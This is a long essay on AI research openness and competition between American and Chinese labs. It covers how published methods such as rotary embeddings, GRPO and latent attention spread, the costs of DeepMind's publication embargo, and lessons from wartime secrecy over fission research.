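Followers also get help that has nothing to do with knowledge. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that Chinese developers have also tried to close the computing gap with smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that Chinese labs also buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning from American suppliers. They think the number of months between Chinese and American models matters less than what would happen to that gap if American companies slowed down.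 A follower that depended on new answers from American models would then slow down too, while one that had absorbed published methods could keep building on them.

Chinese labs could measure the effect of distillation directly. A lab would train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with a rival model's answers and one without, and compare them on private tests. It could repeat the experiment with and without a published training method to see how much the answers and the method each add when the lab already has the other. If labs also disclosed how much of their training text came from other companies' models, outsiders could judge whether the experiment reflected normal practice.

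American companies also have useful data. Anthropic knows when it blocked each distillation campaign and which skills the campaign targeted. If a Chinese lab's next model improved more slowly in those skills than in others, distillation had probably been helping. To measure the effect of papers, researchers could compare how long followers took to adopt methods that leaders published with how long they took to adopt similar methods that leaders kept secret. The leaders would have to reveal the secret methods, and when they first used them, at least to a trusted researcher. Researchers could then use records of staff moves to help determine whether a follower had worked out a secret method itself or hired someone who already knew it.

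## What do leaders learn from followers' publications?

The free-rider argument assumes that leaders learn little from followers. Yet Chinese teams have invented several methods that Western developers now use, so some knowledge does flow back. It is harder to tell how much of it reaches the leaders. The Western developers who openly credit Chinese research are mostly nonprofits and smaller companies, such as Mistral in France, which are followers themselves. The leading American labs rarely describe how they build their best models. Most of the evidence about what they borrow comes from the few models that OpenAI and Google have released with open weights.

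### Residual networks and rotary embeddings

Four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, led by Kaiming He, introduced residual networks in 2015. Until then, adding layers to an image-recognition network beyond a certain depth made it less accurate, even on the images it had trained on. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle have passed their input along unchanged. In a residual network, each small group of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x, and the network passes on x + F(x). This makes it easy to pass the input along nearly unchanged, because the correction only has to be close to zero. The team trained a network with 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition in image recognition.

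Google's 2017 transformer paper cites "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" and puts a residual connection around every attention step. Nearly every current language model, including the closed ones, therefore uses residual connections. The residual learning paper is an imperfect example of a follower's publication, however, because the researchers worked in China for an American company.

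Rotary position embedding is a clearer case. Jianlin Su and five colleagues developed it at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company that was never among the leading developers of language models. In the attention step, a model compares a list of numbers for one token, called a query, with similar lists for other tokens, called keys. Without extra information, this comparison ignores word order. Su's method groups the numbers in each list into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. If a pair turns by 10 degrees per position, it turns by 70 and 100 degrees for tokens 7 and 10, and by 1,070 and 1,100 degrees for tokens 107 and 110. The difference is 30 degrees in both cases, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are rather than where they appear in the text.

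Su first described the method in a series of blog posts. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, explained it in English in April 2021. According to EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, many Chinese researchers were already interested in the method, and the group wanted others to know about it. In the group's tests, the method matched or beat every other available way of encoding position.

Western developers soon adopted rotary embeddings. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a model that used them but otherwise largely copied the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the developers of a programming model made the same switch after a small experiment showed "significant performance gains".

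Leaders use rotary embeddings too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, lists the rotary embedding paper among its references. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* notes that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 uses a variant that rotates only a quarter of the pairs. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a closed model, also reports using rotary embeddings.

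### How GRPO spread

DeepSeek's GRPO reduced the memory and compute that reinforcement learning needs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the older method, PPO, keeps three networks in memory: the model being trained, a fixed reference copy that limits how far the model drifts, and a value network that estimates reward. GRPO removes the value network, which roughly halves memory and compute according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey. Removing one of the three networks can cut memory by more than a third because the value network is also trained, and training a network takes much more memory than storing a fixed copy.

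Mistral used GRPO for its first reasoning model. Its report, *Magistral* (2025), credits DeepSeek with "crucial insights" into how to train such models. GRPO keeps two of PPO's three networks, and Mistral cut that to one by removing the reference copy, because the model drifted far from it anyway.

Mistral also borrowed from DAPO, the project in which researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results. In GRPO, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set percentage. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability gets no push beyond 1.2%, so unusual reasoning steps become more common only slowly. DAPO raised the upper limit, and Mistral set its own between 26% and 28%. Mistral also adopted DAPO's penalty for overlong answers. Reinforcement learning raised the larger Magistral model's score on the 2024 AIME by nearly 50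 points, without using any answers from other reasoning models.

The Allen Institute for AI made similar changes for *Olmo 3*. It also stopped dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as another team had proposed. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times. With the division, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one and 1 if half the answers are correct. Without it, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so very hard questions dominate the training less.

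DeepSeek published its research and could learn from Mistral's in return. Mistral reported failed experiments and results that contradicted earlier papers, and described the system it had built to keep chips busy during training. A leader can read Mistral's report for free and benefit from the combined work of several followers.

There is less evidence that large American companies use these methods in their own products. Meta researchers helped develop the ScaleRL recipe, which uses MiniMax's CISPO, but that work was a published study, not a commercial model.

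### Who uses latent attention?

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a model with 675 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Mistral released the weights but no technical report, so Raschka worked out the design from them. The language part has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, including latent attention, but has half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral probably trained the model from scratch, because the model divides text into tokens differently from DeepSeek-V3.

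Mistral kept latent attention in its next generation of models. According to the documentation for *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model*, NVIDIA's code for Mistral 4 reuses its code for DeepSeek-V3's attention and adds a long-text adjustment from Meta's Llama 4.

The American startup Arcee took other parts. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion per token. Raschka compares its many small experts to DeepSeek's, and its gated attention, which adjusts the strength of the attention step's output, to a feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

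The leading American companies have mostly not adopted DeepSeek's latent attention in the models that outsiders can inspect. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 models, of which 36 use latent attention or a close relative and 96 use grouped-query attention or something similar, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Most of the 36 are Chinese, although three are Mistral's. Google researchers introduced grouped-query attention in 2023. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss, which came out 15 months after DeepSeek described latent attention, and Google, NVIDIA and Amazon have also used it in recent open models. These companies' closed models may be different, but outsiders cannot check.

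### Chinese models in research and business

Many researchers outside China also run Chinese models. This is evidence about open weights more than about papers, but it suggests that work from developers behind the frontier is useful elsewhere.

In January 2026, WIRED analyzed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen, a Chinese model family, was part of more than 60 with US authors. These are only about 2% and 1% of the papers, and the analysis compares one model family from each country, but researchers in both countries clearly use each other's models.

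*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covered far more papers. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used software to judge from the surrounding text whether the authors had used a model or only mentioned it. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The software agreed with its training labels in 89% of cases.

About 60% of the papers used several families of models, often to compare them. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of these papers, almost as often as OpenAI's GPT models (64.6%). Papers that used a single family better indicate what researchers prefer. GPT's share of those fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while Qwen reached 22.0% and Llama 8.6%.

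Dunivin then looked at where the authors of single-family papers worked. The figures below allow for differences between fields.

| First or last author | Used a Chinese open model, 2023 | Used a Chinese open model, 2026 | Used another open model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No apparent link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Use outside China has therefore grown about 30-fold from almost nothing, but researchers with no link to China still choose other open models twice as often. The figures for 2026 may be too low, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of that year's Qwen papers, compared with 77% of all single-family papers. He concludes that scientists are turning to particular Chinese models because they perform well, not out of a commitment to openness. Alibaba probably benefits, since findings from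 experiments on Qwen apply most directly to Qwen.

Some American companies build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. Microsoft sells access to DeepSeek-R1 through its cloud service, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), although the US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Airbnb and Microsoft save money this way, but neither case shows that a leading lab learned to build a better model.

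Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often refer to Chinese models in their papers, but US patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, even though they frequently mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave Chinese models out of patents for legal and political reasons. If so, patents understate the influence of Chinese models. American companies may also use Chinese models less in the products they patent.

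### Do leaders read followers as closely?

Followers have an obvious reason to read everything a leader publishes, but a leader might pay less attention to followers' research and miss useful ideas. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, looked for signs of this in chemistry, a field in which China is strong. Articles by Chinese authors received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. These raw counts cannot show whether American chemists overlooked good work or found it less useful.

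The same economists measured home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite their compatriots, in *Paper Tiger?*. If a country wrote 20% of the world's papers and nationality made no difference, about 20% of its researchers' citations would go to the country's own papers, so a share of 50% would indicate a strong home bias. China had the largest home bias of any major country in nearly every scientific field. After correcting for it, Qiu and colleagues ranked China fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

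Home bias in citations casts some doubt on Min and colleagues' evidence that Chinese AI research was gaining influence, because part of the rise in highly cited Chinese papers may have come from Chinese researchers citing one another. But home bias does not prove that foreigners neglect Chinese work, since Chinese researchers could cite one another heavily even if foreigners cited them fairly.

AI may also differ from chemistry. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. Dunivin found a large difference, but he counted only papers whose authors had used a model. Both results could be true if American researchers know about Chinese models but choose them less often. American labs are also well placed to follow Chinese research. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, US companies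 and institutions rely heavily on talent from China, which means many of their researchers could have read Su's blog posts in the original.

Citations are a poor guide to what the leading labs read, because a lab that publishes little also cites little. OpenAI, for example, could study every DeepSeek paper without citing any of them.

Politics could make leaders less aware of followers' work. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the previous conference. Such a rule would mainly hurt people outside China, since Chinese researchers could still read everything the conference published.

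### When the leader becomes the free rider

Suppose that in one year American labs find ten useful methods and Chinese labs find five different ones. If both publish 80% of their findings, the American labs end the year with 14 methods and the Chinese labs with 13. If the American labs publish only two of their ten, they still have 14, but the Chinese labs have only seven. The American labs are then the free riders, since they learn four of the five Chinese methods and share only two of their own.

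OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, and DeepSeek later published a detailed account of how it had trained R1. OpenAI could therefore read about DeepSeek's experiments without disclosing its own.

Critics of publication reply that papers from behind the frontier are worth less to a leader, because it has often made the same discoveries already. If the American labs had privately found three of the four methods that Chinese labs published, they would gain one method instead of four. In the case of R1, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because o1 was released before R1. OpenAI may have benefited from the R1 paper mainly by learning which of its secret ideas had become public.

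The order of releases also supports the critics. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes a pattern in which an American lab releases a frontier model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model soon comes close to it. But a developer can be behind overall and still be ahead on one component. Leaders adopted rotary embeddings from Zhuiyi, which had no leading model of its own.

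Followers' research may also be especially useful for cutting costs. Jin and colleagues found that after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Chinese research shifted towards using less computation and running models more cheaply. Leaders benefit from such methods too. If a method cuts the cost of running models by 10%, a company that spends $100 million a year running them saves $10 million, while one that spends $10 billion saves $1 billion. Both save the same proportion, so the method doesn't change the gap between them.

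The critics' reply is strongest for discoveries that require a lot of compute, because leaders are likely to make those first, and weaker for ideas that a small team can test, such as a better way to encode position. We can't say how much leaders gained overall without knowing what they already had when each Chinese paper appeared. But the public record shows that they adopted at least one important method from a Chinese company, and that other Western developers adopted several more.

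### Will Chinese labs keep publishing?

Chinese labs have political and commercial reasons to be open. Jin and colleagues found that government policy documents link openness to building a large developer community, influencing technical standards, and depending less on foreign technology. One goal of a 2025 policy called "AI Plus" is a thriving open-source ecosystem. Dunivin points out that companies can use an open model to attract developers and undercut rivals who charge for access. Liang's reasons for publishing included the pride researchers take in seeing others build on their work.

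American restrictions may have strengthened the case for openness. Around major US policy announcements, the number of copies developers made of Chinese language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Other events could explain part of the difference, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only weeks after the chip controls of October 2022.

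Several of these reasons apply mainly to companies that are behind. A follower with few paying customers loses little by giving its model away, but it has more to lose once it catches up. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private while releasing smaller models, so this was not a clear change of policy. However, VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity-Large-Thinking* reports that key technical leaders have left the Qwen team, which could affect its future releases.

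Closed weights would matter more if companies also stopped publishing detailed papers. Raschka could identify Mistral Large 3's design without a report because he had the weights. If a company releases neither weights nor papers, its rivals can learn only from the finished product.

The Chinese government may also begin to control AI exports. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that papers or open-source releases have already made public. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

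The exemption protects access to methods that are already public, such as GRPO and latent attention. Its effect on new methods is less clear, because they are not yet public when a company decides to publish them. If the final rules treated a first publication as an export, a lab might need permission before releasing a paper on a listed technology. Even a simple licence could cause delays or make companies more cautious. This would probably hurt Chinese labs more than American ones, because Chinese labs rely on one another's papers for much of what the Western leaders no longer publish.

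## What would a leader gain and lose by withholding research?

### What the transformer cost Google

Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Investors later worried that Google had given up its early lead to OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research To Give Google* (2025).

Publication was only part of the reason Google fell behind. As Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out, Google was late to use its own breakthrough. It had more than five years to release a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Withholding the research might have slowed OpenAI, but it would not have made Google release a chatbot sooner. If Arrow was right about monopolists, Google might have waited even longer without a rival.

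Google also benefited from what others did with the transformer, such as OpenAI's scaling laws and the rotary embeddings developed in China. It could even learn something about OpenAI's secret work. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) observes that DeepSeek's R1 showed openly what OpenAI had been doing privately since o1. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have had to make more of these discoveries itself. Nobody knows whether the discoveries were worth as much to Google as the business it lost by publishing.

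Google stayed competitive despite the loss. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google could afford a slow start. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that it relies less on debt to pay for AI infrastructure than the other largest cloud companies do. A small company that gave away such a valuable invention might not have recovered.

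The United States did not share Google's loss. If the paper moved $100 billion of future profit from Google to OpenAI, Google's shareholders would be worse off, but the money would still go to an American company, and customers would gain from the competition. The country loses only through the help the paper gave foreign developers such as DeepSeek. Whether publication was good for the United States depends on how that help compares with the value of having several leading American developers, not on how much Google lost to OpenAI.

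### What a six-month delay buys

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish by introducing stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. One said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

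An embargo delays a rival's access to a method by at most the length of the embargo, and by less if the rival learns about the method another way. Suppose DeepMind finishes a paper on January 1 and a rival would need four months to build a working version from it. If DeepMind publishes at once, the rival is ready at the end of April. If DeepMind waits until July 1 and nothing leaks, the rival is ready at the end of October, six months later.

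Now suppose the method leaks after two months, on March 1. If the leak contains everything in the paper, the rival is ready at the end of June, and the embargo gains DeepMind only two months. A leak is more likely to reveal the main idea without the details. If the rival would then need six months instead of four, it has done two-thirds of the work when the paper comes out on July 1. With the paper's help, it finishes the rest in about 40 days, so the embargo gains DeepMind a little over three months.

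The effect on a rival's products is less regular, because some methods are useful only at the start of a training run. If a rival begins a new run every eight months, a two-month delay will make it miss a run about one time in four and wait eight more months for the next. The rest of the time the delay has no effect, so the average setback is still two months.

If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a rival that received every new method six months late would need about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader for the same result. With a two-month delay, it would need about 1.2 times as much. Both figures are small compared with a tenfold gap in compute, and they overstate the effect of DeepMind's policy because other laboratories also produce new methods. But the embargo covers only papers that are eventually released, and DeepMind may never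 release its most valuable methods.

### Does secrecy drive researchers away?

Many AI researchers want to publish, so a company that stops them may find it harder to recruit. A former DeepMind researcher complained that the company now "cares more about product" than about getting results out for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Even with a six-month embargo, researchers can lose credit for a discovery if someone else publishes it first.

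The data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

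But DeepMind had other problems at the time. Current and former staff blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Some had joined to do open-ended science and disliked the shift to commercial products. Fortune reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed two release dates in the summer of 2026. The two hiring ratios are also more than three years apart, so they don't show whether the decline began before or after the rules changed.

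OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their most important methods secret, yet in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Evidently, a secretive company can still attract researchers if it offers them enough in other ways.

These ratios partly result from growth. Since 2022, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If 10% of these staff left each company every year, DeepMind would need to hire 3.7 people for each one who left to keep growing at that rate, OpenAI 10.7 and Anthropic 16.2. Anthropic's ratio would be more than four times DeepMind's, even though people were equally likely to leave either company.

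If strict rules drive researchers away, they also make secrets harder to keep. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI and took what they knew with them. These are the commercial rivals Google most wanted to keep that knowledge from, but all three are American.

### Duplicated work and less outside checking

When domestic laboratories keep secrets from one another, each has to pay for the same discoveries. Suppose one of four American laboratories finds a method that would cost each of the other three $100 million to find. Publishing it would save those three a total of $300 million. It would also save Chinese developers $100 million, assuming that the first of them to find the method would publish it. Secrecy would therefore cost American companies three times as much as it would cost their Chinese rivals.

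The smaller cost could still hurt more, because MiniMax spent about $141 million on research compute in a year and might not be able to afford a $100 million search. The American company with the secret has a reason to keep quiet even when the country would be better off if it published, since its competitors pay the whole $300 million.

Outsiders have warned that DeepMind's rules will slow the whole field. One is the startup chief executive quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), though startups have an interest in free research. Like Arrow, Bruegel sees a trade-off between sharing knowledge and rewarding investment. It thinks AI developers still need some protection, but less than earlier innovators did, because AI itself makes innovation cheaper.

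Secrecy also means that fewer people check the results. Sherwood News reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing weak results for Google's models and work exposing flaws in OpenAI's. Rivals would learn little about how to build a model from a paper that shows Gemini doing badly on a test, so the free-rider argument gives no reason to withhold such a paper. Customers and other researchers would learn something useful from it, and they might find mistakes in the test.

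### Is a slower lead better than a shared one?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that even if strict security slowed American research, the United States would do better to make progress at 90% of full speed and keep all of it than to go at full speed and have everything stolen at once. He is writing about protection against theft, but his reasoning could also apply to withholding papers.

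The comparison assumes that secrecy slows the leader by only 10%, and that followers learn everything if the leader publishes and nothing if it doesn't. The table shows the effect of changing two of these assumptions. It starts with both sides level and assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year when everyone shares them. The follower's pace under secrecy includes its own discoveries and anything that leaks. The other columns show how many times more efficient the leader's methods are than the follower's after two years.

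| Follower's pace under secrecy, as a share of the shared pace | Leader's advantage if secrecy slows it by 10% | Leader's advantage if secrecy slows it by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 0.8 times (follower ahead) |

Aschenbrenner's comparison corresponds to the first row, where the follower makes no progress. If the follower can manage 80% of the shared pace, secrecy gains the leader very little and makes its own methods about 20% less efficient than they would be with sharing. The leader would be a year ahead after two years only if the follower's pace were less than half the shared pace. Followers have mostly stayed within months of the leaders since Western laboratories became more secretive, which suggests their pace is well above half, though some of their progress came from distillation.

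Aschenbrenner's 10% is also an illustration, rather than a measurement, of how much security slows work inside a laboratory. The slowdown could be much greater if American laboratories also stopped learning from one another.

Aschenbrenner has better support for his claim that companies can keep secrets. Several people told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to erase a trading firm's advantage, yet firms such as Jane Street keep theirs. He thinks only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a breakthrough, so the laboratory could vet and monitor them closely. This supports guarding a few details, which a laboratory could do while publishing much of its other work.

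### Wartime research on fission

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the secrecy physicists imposed on themselves before the United States entered the Second World War. Researchers had discovered in December 1938 that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, feared that Germany would use such a reaction to build a bomb and tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing.

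Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, describes how close Szilard came in 1939 to getting physicists to withhold their results. Physicists at Columbia University agreed to delay their papers, and leading British scientists promised to cooperate. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. In April they published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The estimate led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries soon began official research.

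The better-known secret concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a material called a moderator to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi was angry when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and Germany concentrated on heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart says publishing Fermi's result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Aschenbrenner goes further and says Bothe's error "ultimately doomed" the German project.

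More recent research casts doubt on this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. It expresses absorption in millibarns, where lower is better.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best German graphite (Bothe) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
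| Pure carbon (Bothe) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon (Fermi and Anderson, 1940) | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Bothe was wrong about pure carbon but right that German graphite was unsuitable. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American graphite was better mainly because its makers had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Fermi's first figure was probably close to the truth by accident, since his graphite was also impure. When American researchers repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

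German scientists also found the problem without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within a few months of Bothe's experiment, and a German army review in February 1942 mentioned it but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get. Fermi's paper might have made the Germans suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given them better graphite. Their position resembled that of an AI developer that understands a method but lacks the chips to use it.

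Secrecy also had drawbacks for those who practiced it. The British, who were American allies, also thought carbon an unlikely choice, and Weart suggests that Fermi's result could have changed their minds. In Germany, the army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's discovery. Park and colleagues also found that both countries had relied on the same incorrect measurement from 1935, and neither noticed the error during the war.

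### Did the silence alert the Soviet Union?

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. This account comes from a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

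The silence did alert Flyorov, but his letter may have had no effect. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report in October 1941 that said a bomb was feasible, and they later learned of German work as well. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and made it a crash program only after Hiroshima.

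Holloway also describes a case in which publication helped the Soviets. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a paper on calculating how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction, though he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms. The German invasion then stopped their work, so they could not immediately use this important result.

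A rival would learn less today if a leader suddenly stopped publishing. Flyorov had to infer that an American project existed, whereas AI companies announce their products and compete openly for customers. A rival might still infer from a gap in a company's papers which kind of research the company considers most valuable.

### Secrecy, delay or partial withholding

A leader that wants to share less can keep everything secret, delay its papers, or publish them without the most useful details. These policies have different drawbacks and depend on different assumptions.

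| Policy | What it costs the leader | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything secret | Outside corrections and improvements, and some recruits | Followers cannot find or obtain the methods in other ways, and the longer lead is worth more than outsiders' contributions |
| Delay papers | Later feedback, and sometimes the credit for a discovery | The methods stay secret during the delay, and a few months' lead is valuable |
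| Leave out key details | Readers cannot fully check or build on the work | The missing details are expensive to rediscover |

Complete secrecy relies on more of the critics' premises than any other option. It makes sense only if publication is what makes imitation cheaper, followers can use what they read, and followers gain more from it than the leader does. Delaying publication also requires the first two premises to hold, but the leader loses less if the third is wrong, because outsiders eventually see the work.

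Whether partial withholding works depends mainly on whether the first premise holds for the missing details. StepFun's formula for the learning rate shows how leaving out details can protect little. Suppose the company had published the form of the equation without its three constants. A rival could then have estimated the constants from a few dozen small training runs instead of thousands.

Details that emerge only in long training runs are better candidates for withholding. DAPO had to rediscover several before it could match DeepSeek's score. But it published them within months, so even these gave DeepSeek only a temporary advantage. Leaving details out can also waste the time of researchers who pose no competitive threat, such as academics trying to check a result.

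In 1940, physicists found a way to reduce some of the disadvantages of secrecy. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones only among selected researchers. Breit expected to publish the rest later with their original dates, so their authors would get credit. Physical Review printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024). Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for not publishing. AI companies now do much the same with high salaries and shares.

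Breit's system let American scientists learn from one another while keeping their results from Germany, so it avoided much of the duplicated work that secrecy causes. AI companies would find this system harder to copy because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be giving their secrets to their closest competitors, whereas the physicists weren't selling competing products. The companies also have thousands of employees among them, which would make it much harder to keep those secrets from everyone else.
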